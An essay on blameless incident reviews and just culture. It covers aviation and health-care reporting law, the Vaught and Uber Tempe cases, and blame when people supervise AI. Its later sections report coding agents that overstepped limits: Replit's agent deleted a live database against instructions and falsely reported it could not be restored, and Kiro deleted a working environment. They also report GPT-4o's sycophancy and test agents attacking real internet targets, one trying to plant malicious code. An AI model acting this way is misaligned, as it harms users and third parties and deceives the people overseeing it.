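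Blameless writing can also become merely polite. Google illustrates blameless writing with two requests to rewrite an unreliable system, one angry and one cheerful. Neither accuses anyone, and the cheerful one gives little more information than the angry one about why the system keeps failing. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* warns against the related habit of not discussing mistakes at all. Phil's meeting went well because the group examined exactly what he had misread.

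The SNAFUcatchers report distinguishes blame (attributing a bad outcome to something) from sanctions (penalties). Many organizations that call their reviews blameless have only given up sanctions, and they find even that hard after a costly failure. When losses are large, senior managers take more control, and reviews may become "stage plays" in which people make carefully vetted statements and avoid certain topics. This builds outcome bias into company procedure, because a small mistake with expensive results gets a less open inquiry than the same mistake with minor results.

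A more serious weakness for the second story approach is that reviewers rarely looked beyond the technology, even in the ordinary reviews. They seldom asked about staffing, management or the pressure to release software quickly. A review may therefore avoid blaming an engineer without examining the blunt end.

Completing the follow-up actions is a separate problem. At the workshop companies, these actions commonly went onto a to-do list that someone "may" review later, and few people read the archived reports. One participant called the archive a "write-only memory". Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* site lists a publication devoted to planning and carrying out action items, which suggests that the work doesn't happen automatically there either. In 2017 GitLab opened a public task to track the status of all the other follow-up tasks, so outsiders could see what remained undone. Even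 a well-kept list covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* describes another site-wide failure, which began when an engineer ran a routine task and the tool behaved unexpectedly.

Some practitioners prefer the term "blame-aware", because people will still blame each other even if the company forbids punishment. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that sells incident-response software, explains that an unexpected failure naturally sets off reactions that interfere with understanding it. A facilitator who accepts this will expect someone to say "he should have checked" and can then ask what he would have seen if he had. If an AI coding agent was involved, the person blamed for not checking may be whoever was supposed to supervise it. Being blame-aware also means being truthful with engineers about what the company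 has promised. A manager can promise not to fire anyone for what they say in a review, but can't promise that their colleagues won't think less of them.

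## Whether protecting people from blame makes work safer

A software company can promise not to punish an engineer who describes a mistake, but that promise doesn't bind a court or a regulator. In aviation and health care, where mistakes can kill people, governments have written some of this protection into law. Supporters expect that people who feel safe will report more hazards, and that hearing about those hazards will help organizations prevent accidents. There is fairly good evidence that protected people report more, but much less evidence that this leads to fewer accidents.

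### What the law protects

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Countries are supposed to keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings, unless a national authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

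These rules leave national courts a good deal of freedom. Grams luftfartsblogg (2019), a Norwegian aviation blog, described Swiss prosecutions that ended in the conviction of air traffic controllers. Controllers' organizations condemned the prosecutions, and some critics asked Switzerland to review them in light of ICAO's resolutions on protecting safety information.

American law protects the conclusions of an accident investigation more than its evidence. The parties to a civil suit for damages may not use the NTSB's accident report, so the jury does not hear the Board's opinion about the cause. They can still use its investigators' factual reports.

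The United States also protects people who report incidents. In *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007) traces the country's first reporting system to a TWA flight that hit high ground on its approach to Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. NASA runs the system because it cannot punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts.

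In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body has investigated risks to patients since 2023. It publishes its findings but generally may not disclose what people told it, and unauthorized disclosure is a crime. The High Court can order disclosure if it decides the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations. None of these protections stops police or employers from gathering their own evidence.

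### Denmark's reporting law

In 1997, freedom of information rules forced Denmark's aviation authority to make public what people had reported to it. According to Christensen, a director at the authority, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper presented by Denmark, describes the new system. Pilots, controllers and others must report safety problems, the authority may not disclose the reports, and people can't be prosecuted on the basis of what they reported. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that people must report within 72 hours to get immunity, and that immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer can still retrain controllers or limit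 their duties for safety reasons.

Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international group of aviation organizations. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The figures imply that controllers had previously reported only this kind of incident, and that more than 900 of the new reports concerned other things. Many were probably minor, but most reports in a healthy system are about minor events, according to *Reporting culture*, guidance from Finland's transport regulator, Traficom.

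Immunity may not explain the whole increase in reports. The law that introduced immunity and secrecy also introduced fines for failing to report, and the air traffic company set up a new investigation department and let controllers report by computer. But the earlier drop in reports followed a loss of confidentiality without any of these other changes. Together, that drop and the rise after the law restored confidentiality are better evidence that confidentiality affects reporting than the rise alone would be.

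Denmark's experience also counts against Dekker's claim that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive. The Danish system kept penalties for the worst conduct and added one for failing to report, and people reported far more than before. Fear of punishment can discourage reporting, but evidently a system can impose a legal duty to report, and make some well-defined exceptions to immunity, without having that effect.

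The closest thing to evidence that safety improved comes from runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The reports showed that the problem mainly involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives the number of incursions in Danish private aviation as 23 that year, 52 the next, and then 31, 18 and 9. Denmark was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, so a general collapse in reporting is unlikely to explain the decline. But an unusually bad year is often followed by better ones anyway, and there was no similar airport without a campaign to compare with. The jump to 52 may have occurred because the campaign taught people what to report.

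### What a rising number of reports means

The number of error reports depends on how many errors people make and what share of them they report. Suppose the staff of a hospital ward make 200 errors a year and report 10 percent of them, or 20. The hospital then stops punishing people who admit errors, and the number of reports rises to 60. The ward may now be safer, with 150 errors and 40 percent of them reported, or more dangerous, with 240 errors and 25 percent reported, and the hospital can't tell which from the reports alone.

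Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, encountered this problem in a study of eight units in two hospitals. She expected better-led units to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Units had between 2.3 and 23.7 detected actual or potential harmful errors per 1,000 patient days. The rates were higher where staff thought better of their nurse manager, and the correlation between the error rate and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74.

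Edmondson thought that good managers' staff were probably more willing to report errors, though good managers might somehow cause them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, while errors that the investigators also found in the charts had a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates. In one of the less open units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse who had made a mistake was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

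These correlations are all imprecise because they come from only eight units. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so her study doesn't show that open units were safer. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, found that nursing units that combined good safety practices with trusted managers reported *fewer* medication errors. Both results are plausible, but if people take a high count as a sign of honesty and a low one as a sign of safety, no count could show them that a program had failed.

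Work can also become safer without more reporting. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, told FlightGlobal that an independent study had found improvement in every aspect of air traffic safety except the reporting and sharing of incidents. Eurocontrol attributed the lack of improvement there to the lack of legal protection in most countries. However, the improvement elsewhere included better compliance with safety requirements, not just fewer collisions.

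As with software reviews, a better test would use a measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. Researchers could check a random sample of patients' charts the same way before and after the change, and randomly choose which hospitals changed first.

### Restorative justice at Mersey Care

In 2016, Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in the Liverpool area with about 8,000 staff, began changing how it treated people after incidents. Managers had often suspended staff during investigations. Under the new policy, they suspended staff only if there was evidence of a threat, and they held conversations with everyone affected. This approach, called restorative justice, starts with working out who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it.

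In *Restorative Just Culture*, their evaluation of the change, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues found that disciplinary and suspension cases in two parts of the trust fell from 66 to 37, while reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 percent a year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for face-to-face counseling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378.

These results show little about patients' safety. Suspensions fell mostly because the trust had decided to stop suspending people. The increase in reports began before 2016, and Kaur and colleagues assumed that the true number of incidents had stayed about the same, an assumption that a study of safety would need to test. The trust also had an unusually high number of disciplinary cases in 2014, so some decline was likely anyway.

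The financial claim is weaker still. Kaur and colleagues found savings of about £5 million and assumed that the new policy had caused half of them, which gave a benefit of about £2.5 million. After their corrections for inflation and acquisitions, salary costs were £157 million in each of the two years before the change, then £143 million and £154 million in the next two years, so most of the saving had disappeared by the second year.

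The evaluation team interviewed managers and other senior staff, not the front-line workers whose fear the policy was meant to reduce. Two of the authors worked for the trust, and a third was Dekker, a leading advocate of the approach. Northumbria University, promoting a course on the method that it ran with the trust, later reported that disciplinary investigations had fallen by 85 percent and suspensions by 95 percent, even though the workforce had more than doubled. The policy may well have made Mersey Care a kinder employer, but its effect on patient safety remains unknown.

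### The case for accountability

James Reason supported protecting people who make honest errors but thought a promise of "no blame" went too far. In his foreword to the 2004 roadmap, he objected that a no-blame approach failed to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things. He estimated from the experience of aviation organizations that only about 10 percent of the actions contributing to bad events were culpable. A just culture protects people from blame for the rest, but somebody has to decide which actions are culpable.

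David Marx, an American safety consultant, distinguished four kinds of conduct:

- **Human error:** doing something other than what one should have done, without meaning to.
- **Negligence:** failing to recognize a risk that a reasonable person would have recognized.
- **Recklessness:** consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk.
- **Intentional violation:** going ahead despite knowing or foreseeing the result.

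Marx would punish people for recklessness but not for ordinary negligence, because a negligent person didn't know about the risk. Defenders of punishment reply that the threat of it can make people careful before they act, even if they don't notice the danger later.

Reason's test is a series of questions about each unsafe act. Did the person intend the act and its consequences? Were they under the influence of drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a rule, and was the rule workable? Would an equally qualified and motivated colleague have done the same in that situation? Do they have a history of unsafe acts? The fourth question is called the substitution test, and if the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless.

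Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American physicians and prominent advocates of patient safety, argued in 2009 that hospitals had become too reluctant to penalize clinicians. Their main example was hand washing. A doctor who forgets once needs a reminder, but some doctors habitually skip it even though they have been trained, a sink or dispenser is nearby, and there is good evidence that it prevents infections. They proposed penalties such as a temporary loss of the right to treat patients, once the hospital had made the rule easy to follow, taught it, and checked compliance fairly.

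This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on hindsight. An observer can see whether a doctor washed their hands without knowing whether the patient became infected, and the hospital can penalize a pattern of behavior before anyone is harmed. But the argument doesn't apply to most accidents, which involve a single decision, an ambiguous situation or a rule that people can't always follow.

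Dekker replied in a 2009 article on just culture that the crucial question is who gets to draw the line between honest error and culpable conduct. A manager, regulator, prosecutor or jury decides whether to call an act negligent, and each has different interests and knowledge. New Zealand's aviation authority ran into this problem when it tried to punish only recklessness. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the authority couldn't fully convince pilots of its intentions because the law still made carelessness an offense.

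People also decide in hindsight which actions deserve blame. The roadmap defines negligence partly by a harmful consequence that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and hindsight bias makes people overestimate how foreseeable a consequence was. The substitution test has the same weakness, since colleagues who know that a patient died may sincerely believe they would have noticed the danger. It is fairer to ask colleagues who haven't heard the outcome, or to check what people in the same job normally do.

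Dekker is right about these problems, but they don't show that organizations can do without a line between acceptable and punishable conduct. If nobody draws one in advance, the most powerful person involved will draw it after the accident. Denmark's law still requires someone to interpret "gross negligence", but controllers know beforehand who can see their reports and which conduct the law doesn't protect.

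### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerized medicine cabinet, but the drug didn't come up because it was listed under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override to get access to more drugs, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. Murphey stopped breathing, and she died the next day.

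NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* lists the signs that prosecutors accused Vaught of missing. The table matches them with information that would help apply Reason's substitution test.

| What Vaught did | Why prosecutors thought it mattered | What would help to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Used the override | It bypassed a safeguard and was central to the charge of recklessness. | How often other nurses used it. Vaught said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. |
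| Passed at least five warnings or pop-ups | They indicated that the drug was a paralyzing agent. | How often nurses saw similar messages when they had the right drug. |
| Mixed a powder with liquid | Versed is already a liquid. | How often she had handled each drug. |
| Put a syringe into the vial | The cap read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent", and she would have had to look directly at it. | How often nurses who have picked up the wrong vial notice the cap in time. |

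The override is the weakest part of the case against Vaught. A former colleague, called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get around them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. If the hospital expected nurses to use overrides, Vaught's use of one is weak evidence against her. Two experts told NPR that overrides were common elsewhere too, but that no override should have made vecuronium so easy to obtain.

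Vaught's failure to read the label is harder to excuse, because checking a drug's name is the kind of simple, well-established rule that Wachter and Pronovost had in mind, and nothing in the evidence suggests that the hospital made it impractical. Vaught said she had been "complacent" and distracted by a trainee. But Wachter and Pronovost were mainly concerned with people who habitually ignore a rule, and missing a label once while distracted may be a slip. Janie Harvey Garner, the founder of a large nurses' group, told NPR that she had once switched two powerful drugs and caught the mistake only at a last-minute check. Her story shows that a competent nurse can pick up the wrong drug and that a check can catch the mistake.

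In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult, as Loller reported for the Associated Press. Under Marx's scheme, someone who didn't recognize the risk she was taking would not be punished. But in the roadmap, "gross negligence" is also another name for recklessness, and criminal negligence generally requires a gross departure from ordinary care, so two people could use the roadmap and reach opposite conclusions about Vaught.

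Vaught's case also illustrates Dekker's question about who draws the line. The state health department closed her case without action, then reversed itself, and the nursing board revoked her license. A state investigator testified that the department believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the criminal investigation had covered only Vaught's error, and the hospital received no penalty.

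Prosecuting the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, had some of the effects that critics feared. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* quotes another nurse who said she would no longer use overrides for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. But nobody has measured whether nurses reported fewer errors afterwards. The hospital had concealed the error well before the prosecution. It failed to make the legally required report to regulators and told the medical examiner that the patient, Charlene Murphey, had died of natural causes, and the error came to light through an anonymous tip.

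Some learning followed despite the punishment. Cabinet manufacturers changed their software so that hospitals could require nurses to type up to five letters when searching during an override, though not every hospital adopted the change. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* reports that similar errors continued and that a patient safety group put the misuse of overrides on its list of top technology hazards for 2023. Vaught received three years' probation and by 2026 was a sought-after speaker (Farmer, 2026, *A nurse found guilty of negligent homicide is now a sought-after speaker*).

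A reporting law like Denmark's would not have protected Vaught, because it doesn't cover accidents. The best evidence for protecting people from blame therefore comes from incidents in which nobody was badly hurt, and we can learn little from it about what happens when investigators offer the same protection after a death.

### What families want from an inquiry

Members of the same family may want different things. At Vaught's sentencing, Murphey's son said his mother would not have wanted the nurse to go to prison, but that his father, who still visited the grave three or four times a week, wanted the maximum sentence. Vaught apologized to the family for the error and for how the public campaign in her support might have made them relive their loss.

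A restorative process could have offered the family a direct conversation, but not the punishment the widower wanted. Advocates of the approach say the needs of bereaved families matter too, but the Mersey Care evaluation measured effects on staff and costs, not whether patients or relatives were satisfied.

Families also need to know what happened. APSF's *Enhancing a Culture of Safety Through Disclosure of Adverse Events* explains that the organization that accredits American hospitals requires them to tell patients about certain kinds of harm, including events that require a change in treatment. Investigators can keep interviews confidential and still inform families if they explain their findings fully, but relatives must then trust a summary of evidence they can't examine. Vanderbilt's settlement with the Murphey family went further and barred them from discussing the death in public.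 Much of what the public knows about the hospital's role in the death came from the case against Vaught.

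## Blame when a person supervises an automated system

RaDonda Vaught picked up the wrong drug herself, but people who supervise automated systems can face blame for failing to stop something a machine did. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and prosecutors charged only the woman supervising the car.

### The phone and the television show

On the night of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The system had been driving for 19 minutes when the car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

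The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez was looking down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance lasted from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. Her phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and Uber banned phone use at the wheel.

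Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet that Uber installed for reporting problems, but its log showed no activity. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. If so, her employer's software had distracted her. The camera footage clearly showed that she wasn't watching the road, but not what she was looking at.

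### The system's last six seconds

The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the driving system interpreted Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately "other" and vehicle | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
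| 1.5 | "Other" | Nowhere, though she was partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and trained for them.

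The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, not to make one less severe. It sounded its first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

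Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

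This left Vasquez as the main safeguard. Uber originally put two people in each car but cut the crew to one in autumn 2017, after the tablet made it easier to report problems. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some employees heard that the company wanted to spread labor costs over more miles, though Uber denied that cost was a factor. Five days before the crash, a manager in the self-driving truck division emailed executives urging them to bring back the second person.

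That email probably stood out less in a busy inbox than it does in hindsight. The company's disciplinary records are better evidence of what it knew. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, even though managers rarely checked the videos.

Much earlier research had also described what the NTSB calls automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. In 2013, Google asked employees to supervise self-driving cars on their commutes, and ended the trial within weeks after some typed on their phones or slept. Vasquez was on about her 73rd circuit of the route, and the car had prompted her to take over only once that night, for a few seconds.

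Automation complacency is a better explanation for an operator's wandering attention than for Vasquez streaming a television show. The streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't have prompted it. Months of uneventful trips could have made streaming seem safe, though. Flavio Beltran, an operator who had designed a poster warning colleagues not to use their phones, lost his job for taking a photo in the car. He blamed his lapse partly on being alone, but told Wired that what Vasquez did was far worse. Reason's substitution test gives a mixed result, because other operators did look at their phones but nothing suggests that many of them streamed shows.

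### Could an attentive supervisor have stopped the car?

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact and needed about two seconds to stop. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have avoided Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight road. It concluded that Vasquez would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching.

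Tempe police tested visibility at the site four nights later. An officer in the SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian. Sheila Polk, an Arizona prosecutor who reviewed the case, thought the crash video also probably didn't show the scene accurately. She asked for an expert analysis of what someone in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" at the car's actual speed and in the lighting that night (Polk, 2019).

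Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that very few supervisors of such a reliable system would have avoided Herzberg, even if they had been looking ahead. He reasonably points out that people respond more slowly when they expect the machine to act. But he goes too far in concluding that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". Even late braking would have reduced the car's speed, and nobody can know how quickly Vasquez would have reacted.

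The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Green objects that this ranking contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, in which the distraction is a typical result of the job Uber had designed. The distraction is indeed more prominent in the ranking than in most of the report.

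Green then calls Herzberg's behavior probably the major cause of her death, because she could have waited for a gap in traffic. He rejects this kind of counterfactual when the NTSB applies it to Vasquez. Herzberg's actions also have a partial second story. Brick paving in the median looked like a footpath, and her daughter told Wired that the two of them had often crossed there, sometimes to charge their phones at an outlet in the median. The NTSB considered methamphetamine a possible reason for her decision to cross. The city has since added more signs and replaced the paving with rocks that are hard to walk on.

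### The moral crumple zone

In March 2019, Polk's letter found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber had agreed to pay for Vasquez's criminal defense lawyer, but she lost her job along with the rest of the Tempe test staff.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

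*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash and was published before prosecutors charged Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish argues that this can happen without anyone intending it. Her other cases include Three Mile Island, where newspapers were blaming human error within two weeks of the accident.

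Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that people blamed them more than their control over the plant justified. Applying the idea to Tempe therefore requires asking how much control Vasquez had. She could take over at any moment by touching the wheel or the brake, but she had only seconds to act, while Uber had months to bring back the second operator or check the videos. The idea describes the criminal case well, because the whole punishment fell on one person. It fits the NTSB's report much less well, because much of that report is about Uber.

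### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame in such cases. They first published the experiments as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), then in a journal in 2020. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

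When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether person or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less if it shared control with a person than if a machine filled both roles. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient toward faulty automation.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a machine that fills both roles has made both mistakes and may deserve more blame. However, participants in a second study also blamed machines that shared control less than they blamed a fully autonomous car. They assigned some blame even to passengers in the fully autonomous cars, who had no part in the driving.

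In 2021 Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because the study compared a machine driving alone with a person driving alone. People may judge machines harshly in general but more leniently when there is a human to share the blame. Participants in all of these studies read short invented stories, whereas a real jury would hear much more about the company.

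### Two deletions by coding agents

Many office workers now have a similar role supervising AI agents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

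The second case became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment the system ran in, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking costs in part of mainland China, and called the cause "user error, not AI error". It said an engineer had broader access permissions than they should have had, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

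The table compares what each supervisor could see, approve and stop.

| | Vasquez and the test car | Lemkin and Replit's agent | The engineer and Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **See** | The road, but no warning from the car until 0.2 seconds before impact | The agent's messages, some of them false | The public accounts don't establish what Kiro displayed |
| **Approve** | Nothing, because the car did not ask before acting | Nothing at the crucial moment, because the agent acted without asking | Kiro normally asks before acting, but it is unclear what the engineer approved |
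| **Stop** | The car, by braking or steering within a few seconds | Very little, because nothing in the software enforced his instruction | Possibly the deletion, if Kiro asked first |

Lemkin had the weakest control of the three. He had already seen the agent make changes he didn't want, so it is fair to ask why he kept real records where it could delete them. But Replit sold its product to people who couldn't program, many of whom would not have known to keep test data and live data apart. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the two automatically.

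Despite the argument over "user error", Amazon's account and the newspaper's both describe an agent that acted with an engineer's permissions, and nobody disputes that those permissions allowed the deletion. The phrase "user error" doesn't explain who granted those permissions, or why one engineer could make such a change without a colleague's approval. Amazon's description is reasonable if Kiro presented a clear plan to delete the environment and the engineer accepted it, but much less so if the engineer approved a vague task and Kiro chose the deletion itself.

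Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that a person would choose to delete a working environment to fix a problem as often as an agent would. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. Similarly, Uber put two people in each car when it resumed testing.

### When "the AI did it" is the first story

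Blaming the machine can end an investigation too early, just as blaming its supervisor can. Replit's agent described its deletion of a live database as a panicked mistake. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, and researchers have begun to test such explanations by rerunning the agent. Even an accurate explanation would not show why the agent had access to the live database. Replit's remedy protects customers' data regardless of why the agent acted.

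The same is true of "the software failed to recognize a pedestrian". Green criticizes the NTSB for leaving the software's failure off its list of causes. The failure was important, because Uber's later software braked more than four seconds before impact in Uber's own simulation and avoided the crash. But Uber was testing an experimental system and expected it to make mistakes, so the NTSB concentrated on the safeguards that should have limited the harm. People at Uber had decided on the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes and the single operator. An investigator who stopped at the software would miss most of those decisions.

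An approval step doesn't necessarily give a person real control. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests from an agent will probably read the next one less carefully, just as operators watch the road less carefully when a car rarely fails. To judge an engineer who approved a disastrous command, an investigator would need to know how many requests the engineer received each day, how clearly the requests described the consequences, and how often colleagues rejected one. A record of only the final click would make the engineer look careless, as the last few seconds of video did for Vasquez.

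## Judging the decisions of AI laboratories and evaluators

The staff of AI companies and testing institutes decide which models to release, which safeguards to switch off during a test, and whether an alarm justifies stopping it. When something goes wrong, outsiders judge these decisions with hindsight, as they do a pilot's or a nurse's. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far the public record lets anyone avoid this bias. The organizations wrote most of that record themselves, mostly after the events.

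### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

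OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains the decision. The company's standard tests of the model's behavior had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

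Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the tests over the vibe checks. That may be right, but if the update had turned out well, preferring evidence from users to the taste of a few employees would have looked sensible. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how strong a sign of trouble the testers' unease was at the time.

How strongly a tester's complaint points to a serious fault depends on how often testers complain about updates that turn out fine. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers complain about 8 of those 10. If they also complain about 27 of the 90 sound updates, the chance of a serious fault after a complaint is 8 in 35, or about 23 percent. If they complain about only 4 of the 90, the chance is 8 in 12, or about 67 percent. OpenAI gave no such figures, and its staff could not have known the rate precisely,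 because it had released only five major updates of this kind in the previous year.

The testers' complaint was also vague. Those who worried were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. The description "slightly off" dates from after the launch, when everyone knew what the problem was, and the testers' original notes may have been stronger or weaker.

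The favorable test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, and someone could have worked this out before the launch. People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model was likely to do well in a test of whether users liked it. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch-approval tests measured it.

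This criticism depends less on hindsight than Willison's does, but it still depends on it in part. Sycophancy was one of several faults that the launch tests covered poorly, and we single it out only because we know the outcome. Still, the launch was not urgent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a 23 percent chance of a serious fault would probably have justified spending a few days asking the testers what was bothering them. OpenAI described its choice as either launching the update or withholding it. It later planned an optional early trial for volunteers, which would have been an intermediate option.

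### What AISI already knew about cheating models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in one of these tests acted against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this kind of behavior occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI found no resulting harm.

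AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything to reach it. It did this partly so that they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have access. With the developers' agreement, it had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Both choices were common among organizations that test models. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary before.

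AISI also did not monitor the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, up to three days after the trouble began, and staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI wrote that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

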